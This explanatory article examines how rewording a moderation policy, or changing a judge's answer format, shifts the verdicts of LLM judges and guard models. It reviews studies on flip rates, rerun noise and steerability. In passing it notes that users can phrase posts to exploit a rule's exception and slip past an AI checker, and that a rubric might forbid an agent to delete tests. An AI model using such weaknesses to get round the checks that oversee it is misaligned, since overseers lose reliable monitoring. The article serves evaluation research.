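# How rewording a written policy changes the verdicts of AI moderation judges

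## How a written policy becomes a verdict, and who can change its words

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images or adverts break an online service's rules, and what happens to those that do. Platforms write these rules down, and for years human reviewers applied them with help from fairly simple software. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share of the work. The model receives the written rules together with a post and returns a decision. AI developers use the same method to check what their own models write and do. Because the rules are part of the model's input, an edit to their wording can change the decision, even when the editor did not mean to change the rule.

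Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in mid-2026 that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). In such figures, "AI" may include older software as well as language models that read rules.

### From labelled examples to a policy in the prompt

Early filters looked for banned keywords or exact copies of known files, and small alterations were enough to get past them. Machine learning introduced a process with more steps, which Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe in *Policy-as-Prompt* as the industry standard. Policy staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, on the labelled examples. The classifier never receives the policy text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*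 (2025), it has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

With this approach, changing the policy means gathering new examples and retraining. Relabeling the old data after a revision is often impractical, as Palla and colleagues point out, so a training set can end up with labels from several versions of the rules, along with the annotators' own disagreements. But when a rule's meaning is learned from thousands of labels, one annotator's misreading has little effect.

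The newer method gives the model the rules directly instead of using a labelled dataset. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) described its simplest form, which is to put a policy document into the prompt (the text a model receives as input) along with the text to classify. Willner had been head of trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti head of civic integrity at Meta. A year later, Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the approach "policy-as-prompt" and systematically described its problems. Staff can change a rule by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. The edit may be a single sentence, but Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, observe that how quickly a new rule can go live still depends on drafting, evaluation and trials.

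In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges a piece of content against a policy the customer supplies. It returns a conclusion and its reasoning, which the developer can inspect. The model comes in two sizes, and anyone may download and modify it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a gaming forum could write a policy to identify posts about cheating in the game, and a review site could write one for reviews that look fake.

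This design still relies on labelled examples. The model is an open version of an internal OpenAI tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. The examples taught it to apply written policies in general, whereas an older classifier would have learned one policy. This flexibility takes a lot of computing power, and in some recent launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can also still be more accurate. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading model mainly where harms are new or subtle, or where a developer has too few examples to train on.

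### One decision from start to finish

An invented policy for an amateur writers' forum makes the steps easier to follow:

> Members must not insult other members. Exception: members may harshly criticise one another's writing.

Suppose a member posts: "Your second chapter is dull and the ending makes no sense." The moderation system joins three pieces of text into one input. In notation adapted from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input is

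$$q = \operatorname{concat}(I, P, C)$$

where *I* is the task instruction, *P* the policy and *C* the content. The content is the *item* under judgment. The instruction tells the model what to do with it and fixes the output format, in this case one of two labels, "violation" or "no violation". The model assigns each permitted label *y* a probability $p_\theta(y \mid q)$, where θ stands for its trained parameters. The label it returns is the *verdict*. Removing the post, warning its author or passing it to a human are separate steps, which the platform sets up outside the model.

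The probability depends on the whole of *q*, so moving a comma in the policy can change it, even though a human reader would see the same rule. A small shift won't change the verdict if the model gives "violation" a probability of 0.98, but it can reverse the verdict if the probability is 0.52. If the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, a new phrase in the policy can also change the verdict by changing that reasoning.

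The remark about the dull chapter and "You are an idiot" are both *clear cases*, meaning that informed human annotators would agree on them. "Only a lazy writer would end a story like this" is an *ambiguous case* because it insults the writer through a criticism of the writing, and sensible people could apply either the prohibition or the exception. Rewording the policy would probably matter most for posts like this, though the posts that are borderline for a model may not be the same ones that are borderline for people.

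Real output formats are often more elaborate. Willner and Chakrabarti give a sample hate speech policy with four codes, including HS0 for text that is not hateful and HS1 for the most severe kind. The model must first check whether HS0 fits and stop there if it does; otherwise it picks the most severe code that applies. They compare the categories to a series of sieves, where an item caught by one never reaches the next, so they advise putting common or especially important categories early. Within each category, they recommend listing exclusions before inclusions. They base this advice on practical experience and give no figures, but if they are right, two policies with the same rules in a different order can produce different verdicts.

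### The same structure outside moderation

A *judge* is a language model that reads a policy and an item and returns a verdict. A *guard model* is a judge that its developers have trained further for safety classification, and it is usually smaller and faster than a general model. Examples include gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard, which takes a list of safety categories as input and labels text "safe" or "unsafe". Written rules have different names in different fields. A *rubric* is a set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. A *constitution*, in AI development, is a developer's statement of the principles its models should follow. It is usually broader than a content policy and leaves more room for disagreement about what it requires. Rubrics and constitutions are also policies in the sense that a judge receives them as text and has to apply them.

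A judge can also apply a rubric to the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. If the agent's task is to repair a faulty program, the item being judged is the log of its actions, and the verdict is a pass or a fail. The rubric might forbid the agent to delete tests unless the user asked it to. Like the forum policy, this rubric has one prohibition and one exception, and the exception can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner already judges the output of other models. It evaluates images and videos step by step during generation and blocks unsafe ones. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant material, and the slower Safety Reasoner then reviews it.

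Judges also label training data. The item is then a candidate answer, the policy may be a constitution or a set of labelling guidelines, and the verdict becomes a label or reward used to train another model. The effects of bad wording can last longer here than in moderation, because a platform can correct a rule and judge the affected posts again, but a model trained on skewed labels keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

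### Five challenges

Palla and colleagues name five challenges for policy-as-prompt. Two are technical, and the others are sociotechnical, organisational and matters of governance.

One technical challenge is converting a policy into a prompt. Policy writers used to test a draft on human annotators, who invented edge cases and reported what they found unclear. A prompt has to convey the same intent to a model, but nobody can directly inspect how the model reads it, so the only check is to compare its verdicts with human judgments. The process also lacks a large set of labels between the policy and the verdict to average out a misreading. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, the slides for a conference talk on the work, Palla (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a request for "songs for a guilt-free feast", which looks harmless but may allude to disordered eating.

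The other technical challenge is sensitivity to structure and format. The Spotify team tested this on 2,115 playlist requests labelled by a music platform's moderators. They wrote the policy in several styles (repunctuated, structured with bullet points and sections, concise, verbose, and written for human annotators) and ran each with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 81%, with the structured version best and the verbose one worst. The repunctuated and concise versions had nearly the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance), yet they led to different predictions for the same items. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where two set-ups match in overall accuracy but err on different items.

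GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so the percentages are of historical interest. The verbose text may also have added some content. The warning about averages still applies to newer models, since a platform that compares only overall accuracy before and after an edit can miss every verdict that changed. *Policy-as-Prompt* shows the effect through accuracy by category but does not count individual changes. *Case as Judge* (2026), published in November, proposes a different design partly because minor changes in policy wording can alter decisions on unchanged content.

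The sociotechnical challenge is that using models to apply a policy may change how the policy is written. If models handle crisp, structured rules best, policy writers come under pressure to write that way, even about subjects such as satire that are hard to reduce to such rules. Palla and colleagues compare this with American broadcasting in the 1950s and 1960s, when a standard code made local stations more alike. They argue by analogy and did not measure the effect, but the structured prompt did best in their own test, which shows where the pressure would come from.

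The jobs of writing policy and engineering prompts overlap. Policy authors need to know how models respond to prompts, and engineers who adjust a prompt end up deciding what the policy means in practice, often with no training in policy. This makes governance harder, because a wrong verdict may result from the policy's language, the model's interpretation of it, or both, and several teams contributed to it. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records each change to the prompt and the reason for it. They concede that logging every change is a burden, and that even an unlogged comma may have changed the verdicts.

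### Who can edit the text

Platform staff have the most direct access to a policy's wording. According to Palla, trust and safety teams define what a policy is for, and machine learning engineers structure the prompt. An engineer who turns three paragraphs into bullet points for tidiness has therefore edited the policy the judge receives, perhaps without anyone on the trust and safety team knowing.

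Any business that runs a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy the model applies. OpenAI leaves the choice of policy entirely to the developer, who can write or borrow one and revise it whenever the results are disappointing.

Volunteers have gained a similar power on Reddit, where each community has its own rules and moderators. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a community's rule, while the older Automod tool mostly matched words and patterns. Moderators write the rules and choose whether a suspected violation goes to a queue, gets filtered or disappears automatically. They can also try a rule on older posts first. In an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit promises them logs and a preview before they enable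 the tool. Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested it by August 2026, when Reddit opened it to newly created communities. Reddit said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Many of the rules that the models now apply were therefore written by amateurs for other members to read.

The public has less control over a policy's wording. In October 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, invited comments to inform guidance on LLM-based moderation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026) asks how companies should design, test and audit these systems and how users should be able to appeal. It does not ask about the wording of any particular rule, so any influence commenters have on a policy's wording will be indirect.

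Software can write policies too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) presents Deep Policy Research, a system that drafts a structured policy document. The researchers score each draft by how well a fixed moderation model performs with it in the prompt. On an OpenAI benchmark covering five domains, the system's policies produced higher F1 scores, which penalise both missed violations and false alarms, than prompts with only a definition or a few examples. In several domains they were competitive with expert-written sections. The system drafts new policies, but an automated refiner could use the same kind of score to choose among edits to an existing one. The score would reveal a change in meaning only if that change affected verdicts on the test items.

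Model developers usually leave a customer's policy alone, but they also write instructions that take priority over it. Neumann and colleagues describe this arrangement as a "prompt stack", with the developer's instructions above those of businesses and users. A rule that looks firm to a moderator is only one layer of the stack, and the moderator may be unable to see the layers above it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot guarantee how a community's rules will work, and that LLMs should only assist human decisions.

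### Wording, item and model

A verdict can change because the item changed, because the policy's wording changed or because the model did. Public arguments about AI moderation often confuse these causes. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement but that its Community Standards would stay the same, which meant a new model applying the same wording. In November, Meta employees complained that the AI systems missed nuance and took down posts they should have left up, according to *Guardian* reporting cited in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. This dispute is about models and staffing, so it gives no evidence about the effect of wording.

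To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher edits only the policy and keeps the item and the model fixed. If the verdict on that item changes, the change is called a *flip*. Whether a flip is a fault depends on the edit. "Do not insult other members, though you may harshly criticise their writing" is an *equivalent rewording* of the forum policy because it keeps every duty and exception, so a judge should return the same verdicts as before. "Members must not repeatedly insult other members" is a *threshold change*. It allows a single "You are an idiot", so the verdict on that comment should flip, and a judge that still returns "violation" has failed to follow the policy. A judge's *steerability* is the extent to which its verdicts follow real changes of this kind.

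Some verdicts flip for reasons unrelated to the edit, because language models commonly choose their output partly at random and can return a different verdict when the same prompt is run again. The share of verdicts that change in this way is the *rerun noise*, and subtracting it from the flip rate after an edit gives the *excess flip rate*. If 6% of verdicts change after a rewording and 4% change when the unedited prompt is rerun, the rewording accounts for about two percentage points.

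Users complicate the separation because they can tailor their items to the wording. A member of the writers' forum who knows the exception may present an insult as a comment on somebody's story. Only the item has changed, but the member got the idea from the wording of the rule. Neumann and colleagues note that some volunteer moderators would rather keep their prompts secret for this reason, which leaves members subject to a text they cannot read.

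## Rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged

Someone who tidies a policy without changing any rule expects the verdicts to stay the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* by editing only the safety policy. The judges labelled logs of AI agents at work, rather than social media posts, as "safe" or "unsafe".

### Subtracting the noise

Take a judge *J*, a policy π, a reworded policy π′ and an item τ. The flip indicator records whether the two policies lead to different verdicts on that item:

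$$F(\pi,\pi',\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } J(\pi,\tau)\neq J(\pi',\tau)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average of *F* over all items is the flip rate, and the excess flip rate is then:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{noise}}$$

To measure the noise, Weng and colleagues ran the unedited prompt three times on every item and counted how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagreed. For example, two safe verdicts and one unsafe verdict make two disagreeing pairs. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. At that setting a model should give the same output every time, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change a close verdict.

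GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after an equivalent rewording, but its noise was 6.8%, so the rewording accounts for only 1.1 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts, about 4.3%, but its noise was only 0.7%, so the rewording accounts for 3.6 points. Comparing raw flips would therefore wrongly rank GPT-5.4-mini as more sensitive to wording.

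Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) explain in *JudgeSense* that subtraction works less well for a very noisy judge. They gave 25 judges two wordings of a short instruction and ran each wording twice. When the task was to rate a summary's coherence from one to five, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same score under both wordings 62% of the time, and Llama 3 8B 67%. When the wording stayed the same, Llama repeated its score every time, but DeepSeek did so only 67% of the time. Subtraction therefore attributes a 33-point loss of agreement to the rewording for Llama and a 5-point loss for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's smaller loss doesn't show that it is robust, because a judge that disagrees with itself so often has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result where the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. All the judges in *Beyond Accuracy* meet that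 threshold.

*Beyond Accuracy* may also subtract too much noise. On one of its two datasets, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess flip rate of −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, as if rewording the policy made the judge more consistent than leaving it alone. A possible cause is that Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict of the three reruns as each item's reference, while their noise figure compares single runs with one another. If a judge returns its less common verdict on an item 10% of the time, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. If the flips were counted against the majority, the excess figures for noisy judges are somewhat too low.

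### Which edits count as equivalent

The base policy has six short criteria, such as sharing user data beyond what the user authorised. A separate model, GPT-5.4-thinking, produced the rewrites. Three kinds of edit should leave every verdict alone, and the writers' forum policy can illustrate them. A syntax edit reorders clauses or switches between active and passive. A synonym edit replaces "must not" with "are prohibited from". The last kind moves an exception to the front: "Members may harshly criticise one another's writing. Otherwise, they must not insult other members." (Shuffling whole rules is a different operation, since it can change the meaning of a policy in which earlier rules take priority.)

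Two more edits change the meaning slightly on purpose. One weakens "must not" to "should avoid". The other describes safe conduct before unsafe conduct, which can affect which verdict a reader leans towards when the evidence is incomplete.

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original policy on six dimensions: the force of the command, the conduct it covers, the exceptions, who has to justify what, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious an action must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three found that it preserved all six. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until those passed too.

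Other studies of rewording have weaker checks that the meaning stayed the same. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked people whether pairs of reworded instructions required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. *JudgeSense* relies on automated checks, such as whether both wordings allow the same answers. Its withdrawn first version lacked these checks, and one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

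Even the strict check leaves some doubt about whether the rewrites keep the policy's meaning. In the example of a synonym edit, "authorization" becomes "consent", although an employer can authorise a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. In the example of a moved exception, the rewrite states what is acceptable before what is a violation, much like the safe-conduct-first edit, which Weng and colleagues class as a change of meaning. It is also unclear how many rewrites were checked. The paper reports 500 annotated pairs, but three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 logs would make 1,500.

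### How many verdicts changed

The logs come from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 logs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each. Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 were usable. All four are cheap models of the kind companies use for large volumes of checks. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, on 200 logs. The last four columns of this table give excess flip rates in percentage points.

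| Judge | Rerun noise (%) | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception moved | All three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Moving the exception had the largest effect on three of the four small judges. The paper's headline figure is the 9.1-point effect on DeepSeek, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 14.6. The largest effect in the table is 10.4 points, for syntax on Gemini, but it fell to 2.1 when the researchers collected new verdicts from the same four models, perhaps because the provider had updated Gemini. In the new verdicts, moving the exception still had an effect of 9.5 points on DeepSeek and 5.7 on Claude. On 150 logs from a third collection,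 ATBench, the effects were 4.1 and 4.6 points, respectively.

One of DeepSeek's flips involved an agent that had republished public-health material in a blog post. ASSEBench's human annotators labeled the log safe. DeepSeek also returned "safe" in all three reruns and after the syntax edit, describing the agent's work as harmless retrieval and paraphrasing. After the synonym edit and the exception edit, it returned "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent had not verified its right to use copyrighted text. In another case, the rewording seems to have corrected a mistake. The judge classified an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request as unsafe under the original policy, but as safe after the exception was moved. An excess flip is therefore evidence of inconsistency, but it may raise or lower accuracy.

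For every pair of small judges, rewording flipped both verdicts on less than a fifth of the logs where it flipped at least one. A platform therefore can't assume that a wording that is stable with one judge will be stable with another. Changing the judge had a larger effect than rewording the policy. Under the unedited text, pairs of these judges disagreed on 12% to 37% of logs.

GPT-5.4-mini looks steadier than the other small judges partly because it judged a different mix of logs. On ASSEBench, its excess flip rate was 3.2%, close to the 3.6% of both Claude and DeepSeek. Its overall rate is lower because 40% of its logs came from R-Judge, where its excess flip rate was, oddly, negative. Only 25% of the logs that Claude and DeepSeek judged came from R-Judge.

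GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, which suggests that stronger models may have less trouble with equivalent wordings. But this is a single model tested on 200 logs, and the researchers calculate that they would need about 477 to reliably detect a three-point effect. The model's noise is also a practical problem. About one in sixteen pairs of identical runs disagreed, so a user's chance of getting a different verdict on a rerun is larger than most of the wording effects in the table.

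In a further test, the four small judges received a policy with irrelevant notes attached, such as a version number and a review date. The notes flipped 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, 5.0% of DeepSeek's, 3.5% of Claude's and 2.5% of Gemini's. Subtracting each judge's noise from the main experiment leaves about 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.8 for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and nothing for DeepSeek. But noise should flip verdicts about equally often in both directions, and 35 of the 43 flips went from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that the notes make a policy look stricter. If so, notes that no policy writer regards as part of the rules could lead to more removals.

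### When the threshold really changes

A judge that ignored the policy would pass every test of equivalent rewording, so the researchers also needed to check whether their judges respond to changes in the policy's meaning. They wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six categories. The strict policy uses phrases such as "must not" and "any", and instructs the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy uses phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and instructs the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

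Switching the policy from strict to lenient flipped 32% of Claude's verdicts, 35% of Gemini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Of the 516 flips, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a rule is relaxed.

The numbers in *Beyond Accuracy* don't support its conclusion that judges react to real changes and cosmetic rewrites "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. DeepSeek flipped 70.5% of verdicts after the real change, against an excess of 9.1% after its most disruptive cosmetic rewrite. For Claude, the figures are 32% and 6.4%. Gemini had the narrowest gap, but it still flipped more than three times as many verdicts after the real change.

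There is better support for the narrower claim that moving an exception affected both judges more than weakening a command did. The strict and lenient policies differ in many places at once, so a small change of meaning is a fairer comparison. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9 points for Claude, less than moving an exception did, and −2.5 points for DeepSeek. However, some of the changes may have been too slight to notice, since the annotators found a difference in meaning in only 70% of the rewrites meant to alter it.

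The direction of a flip also doesn't show whether the judge reacted by the right amount. ASSEBench gives every log two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. When the two labels match, switching standards doesn't change the human verdict. DeepSeek changed its verdict on 68% of these logs, and even Claude did so on 31%. The comparison is rough because the experiment's policies differ from the annotators' standards, but it suggests that judges can overreact to words about thresholds.

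### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their tests into a single number, the Policy Invariance Score (PIS), which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{PIS}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta+0.3\,(1-R)+0.3\,U\,]\bigr)$$

Δ is the excess flip rate over the three equivalent edits, with negative values counted as zero. *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. *U* is the share of the judge's flips that are "unreasonable", the researchers' term for flips on clear cases after an equivalent edit.

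For GPT-5.4-mini, Δ is 0.011, *R* is 0.992 and *U* is 0.18. The sum in the square brackets is 0.0044 + 0.0024 + 0.054, or about 0.061, so the score is 1 − 5 × 0.061 = 0.70, which the paper labels "Moderate". For GPT-5.6-sol, Δ counts as 0, *R* is 1 and *U* is 0.31. The sum is 0.093, so the score is 0.54, or "Fragile". The frontier judge scores lower than the small model entirely because of *U*, since it had no excess flips and a perfect record on direction.

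The score is flawed because *U* includes flips that are only noise. GPT-5.6-sol judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench logs, and three of the five policy edits were equivalent. If its noise were spread evenly across logs and edits, two-thirds of the flips would fall on clear logs and three-fifths of those would follow an equivalent edit, so 40% of all flips would count as "unreasonable". The actual figure was 31%. A judge unaffected by wording but with evenly spread noise would score only 0.40, at the bottom of the "Fragile" band.

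The two models' values of *U* aren't comparable either. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench logs were ambiguous, so evenly spread noise would have given it a *U* of 30% rather than 40%.

The researchers deliberately made half the sample ambiguous. They call a log ambiguous when its strict and lenient human labels differ, which is a slightly misleading name because two people applying the same standard might still agree on many of these logs. Only about 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous in this sense, so they picked 150 ambiguous logs and 150 clear ones to have enough of each. Including so many borderline cases hardly exaggerated the effect of rewording. The excess flip rate was 2.7% on clear logs and 3.8% on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek. The excess flip rate on clear logs is a better measure of unreasonable behaviour than *U* because it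 removes the noise.

The factor of 5 in the formula should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose it so that the worst result, a pessimistic estimate for Gemini, would land near zero. They report a more than twentyfold spread between Gemini's 0.03 and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70, but without the factor the two judges would score about 0.81 and 0.94. The researchers acknowledge that the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect their own view of how much each failure matters.

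Repeating the experiment with a second policy, built around ASSEBench's risk categories, changed the judges' ranking. GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four small judges to the largest, 6.1%, while Claude's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28, which the paper labels "Unreliable", to 0.66, the highest of the four. A good score under one policy is therefore weak evidence about how a judge will behave under another.

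Weng and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge with the policy it will apply. They also propose a reporting form, the Judge Card, which a platform could fill in before releasing a new wording. The form records the exact model version, test date, policy, output settings, noise, excess flip rate for each edit, strict-to-lenient results and number of unreadable answers. These separate figures are more useful than the score because they show whether a judge's problem is noise, sensitivity to wording or a failure to follow the policy.

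### Shorter instructions and other tasks

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran a test closer to ordinary content moderation. The benchmark contains about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, and a model has to decide whether to flag each one. Hu reworded the instruction for four small open models on three of the datasets to see whether a model's typical error would change from mostly flagging harmless content to mostly missing harmful content. The typical error stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

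That result conceals some very large shifts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless items in a dataset called XSTest under the original instruction and 49% under the paraphrase, so at least 48 in every 100 harmless items received a different verdict. This counts as stable in Hu's summary because false alarms remained the model's main error. On a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the harmful items before the paraphrase and 50% after it. Qwen2.5-7B's error rates never changed by more than four percentage points. Noise can't explain the large shifts, because repeated runs in the same benchmark gave almost identical error rates. *Safety-Flag* describes no annotator check like the one in *Beyond Accuracy*, so the paraphrase may have slightly changed the instruction's threshold. All four models are also old and small by current standards.

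Hu then kept the instruction's wording and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". This reversed the typical error in four of the 12 combinations. On the moral judgments, the share of harmful items that OLMo-2-7B missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Answer labels are part of the output format, so a platform can shift verdicts by changing how the judge has to reply, even if the policy text stays the same.

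Scores on a scale appear to be less stable than choices between two options. In *JudgeSense*, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points when judges rated coherence from one to five, by about 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and after Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded their threshold of two points. None of these tasks involves a content policy, but many policies require a severity level, which is also a rating on a scale.

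Human judges are not perfectly stable either. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five language models scored 0.89 on identical reruns but averaged about 0.40 across five wordings of the same instruction. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions scored 0.80. An earlier study they cite found that paraphrasing guidelines lowered human agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. Human agreement is therefore a more realistic standard for a judge than verdicts that never change, and the models in this experiment fell well short of it.

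The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the tasks used scales of up to ten points and this kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. The models did better on tasks with concrete criteria, averaging 0.69 when deciding whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, compared with 0.28 when rating open-ended answers.

### Flips that come from the scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from faulty scoring of the output. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about tests of language models' knowledge. A reworded question may lead a model to phrase the same correct answer differently, and a rigid scoring program will then mark it wrong.

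One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompts, and compared scoring methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions when scoring relied on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. When another language model instead compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a careful rule-based program did about as well as a language model, so the problem is rigid scoring, not the use of rules itself.

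Rewording a prompt can still change whether an answer is right, even when the scoring is good. Human annotators checked a sample of answers and found that 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did.

Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the models under test but kept the judge's instructions fixed. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that these results therefore can't show that a judge is insensitive to changes in its own instructions. The scoring errors Hua and colleagues describe, in which synonyms are misread, are also unlikely when the verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe".

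Scoring can still distort the results when the software can't parse a judge's answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* this happened often with Gemini 3 Flash. Its 245 usable logs gave 735 comparisons between the original policy and an equivalent rewrite, and in 153 of them the answer under the rewrite was unreadable. *Beyond Accuracy* reports an excess flip rate of 7.6% with these comparisons left out, as in the table above, and 26.6% with all of them counted as flips. Weng and colleagues asked for a fixed format in the prompt but did not use the providers' tools for enforcing one, partly because Gemini's tool did not work reliably. A platform that enforces the format might see far fewer of these failures, but it would still have to deal with flips among readable verdicts.

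## Changes of meaning that judges fail to follow

When a platform changes a rule on purpose, the verdicts may stay the same. Suppose the writers' forum replaces its exception with a ban on harsh criticism of other members' writing. The comment "Your second chapter is dull and the ending makes no sense" should now be a violation. If the judge still returns "no violation", the forum is in effect still enforcing the old rule, and its staff may not find out until somebody complains.

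### Measuring steerability

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, looked for this failure in 13 judges. Ten were general models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet down to a model with three billion parameters. The other three were guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4. For a judge *j*, items $x_1,\dots,x_N$, an old policy *s* and a new policy *s′*, they define steerability as:

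$$\text{Steer}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i\mid s')\neq f_j(x_i\mid s)\}$$

Here $f_j(x_i \mid s)$ is the judge's verdict on an item under policy *s*, and the bold **1** is the flip indicator. The formula is the ordinary flip rate, applied to an edit that should cause flips. A judge scores just as well for flipping the wrong items as the right ones, and rerun noise also raises the score. The researchers therefore also worked out how many verdicts the new policy should change and checked the judges' accuracy under it.

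This required no new annotation because the annotators had recorded each item's topic and severity separately. The base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It generally allows neutral information on these topics and forbids other content about them. One variant makes everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. The other makes any mention of the five topics unsafe, so even asking where to find resources on self-harm breaks the rule.

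The main test used 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The policy variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points. When the researchers removed the policy, accuracy stayed within two points of its level with the base policy. The base policy had therefore added almost nothing to what the judges had learned in training, and a test with that policy alone could not have shown whether they were following it.

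The judges' balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe items equal weight, was only 67% under the base policy, partly because the safe requests closely resembled unsafe ones. When the stricter variant made a harmless question a violation, a judge that had already flagged it by mistake did not need to change its verdict, so some of the unchanged verdicts are earlier errors that became correct. These errors can't be the main explanation, because balanced accuracy dropped to 57.5% under one variant and 54.1% under the other.

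How badly judges fail also depends on the task. When judges assessed a chatbot's answers to the same requests, balanced accuracy fell by only about four points under each variant. On Sorry-Bench, a public collection of responses to harmful requests, balanced accuracy rose by two points under one variant and fell by five under the other.

Judges that followed one variant tended to follow the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with agreement with human labels, so high accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a judge will follow an unusual policy.

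### Taking the word "safe" out of the task

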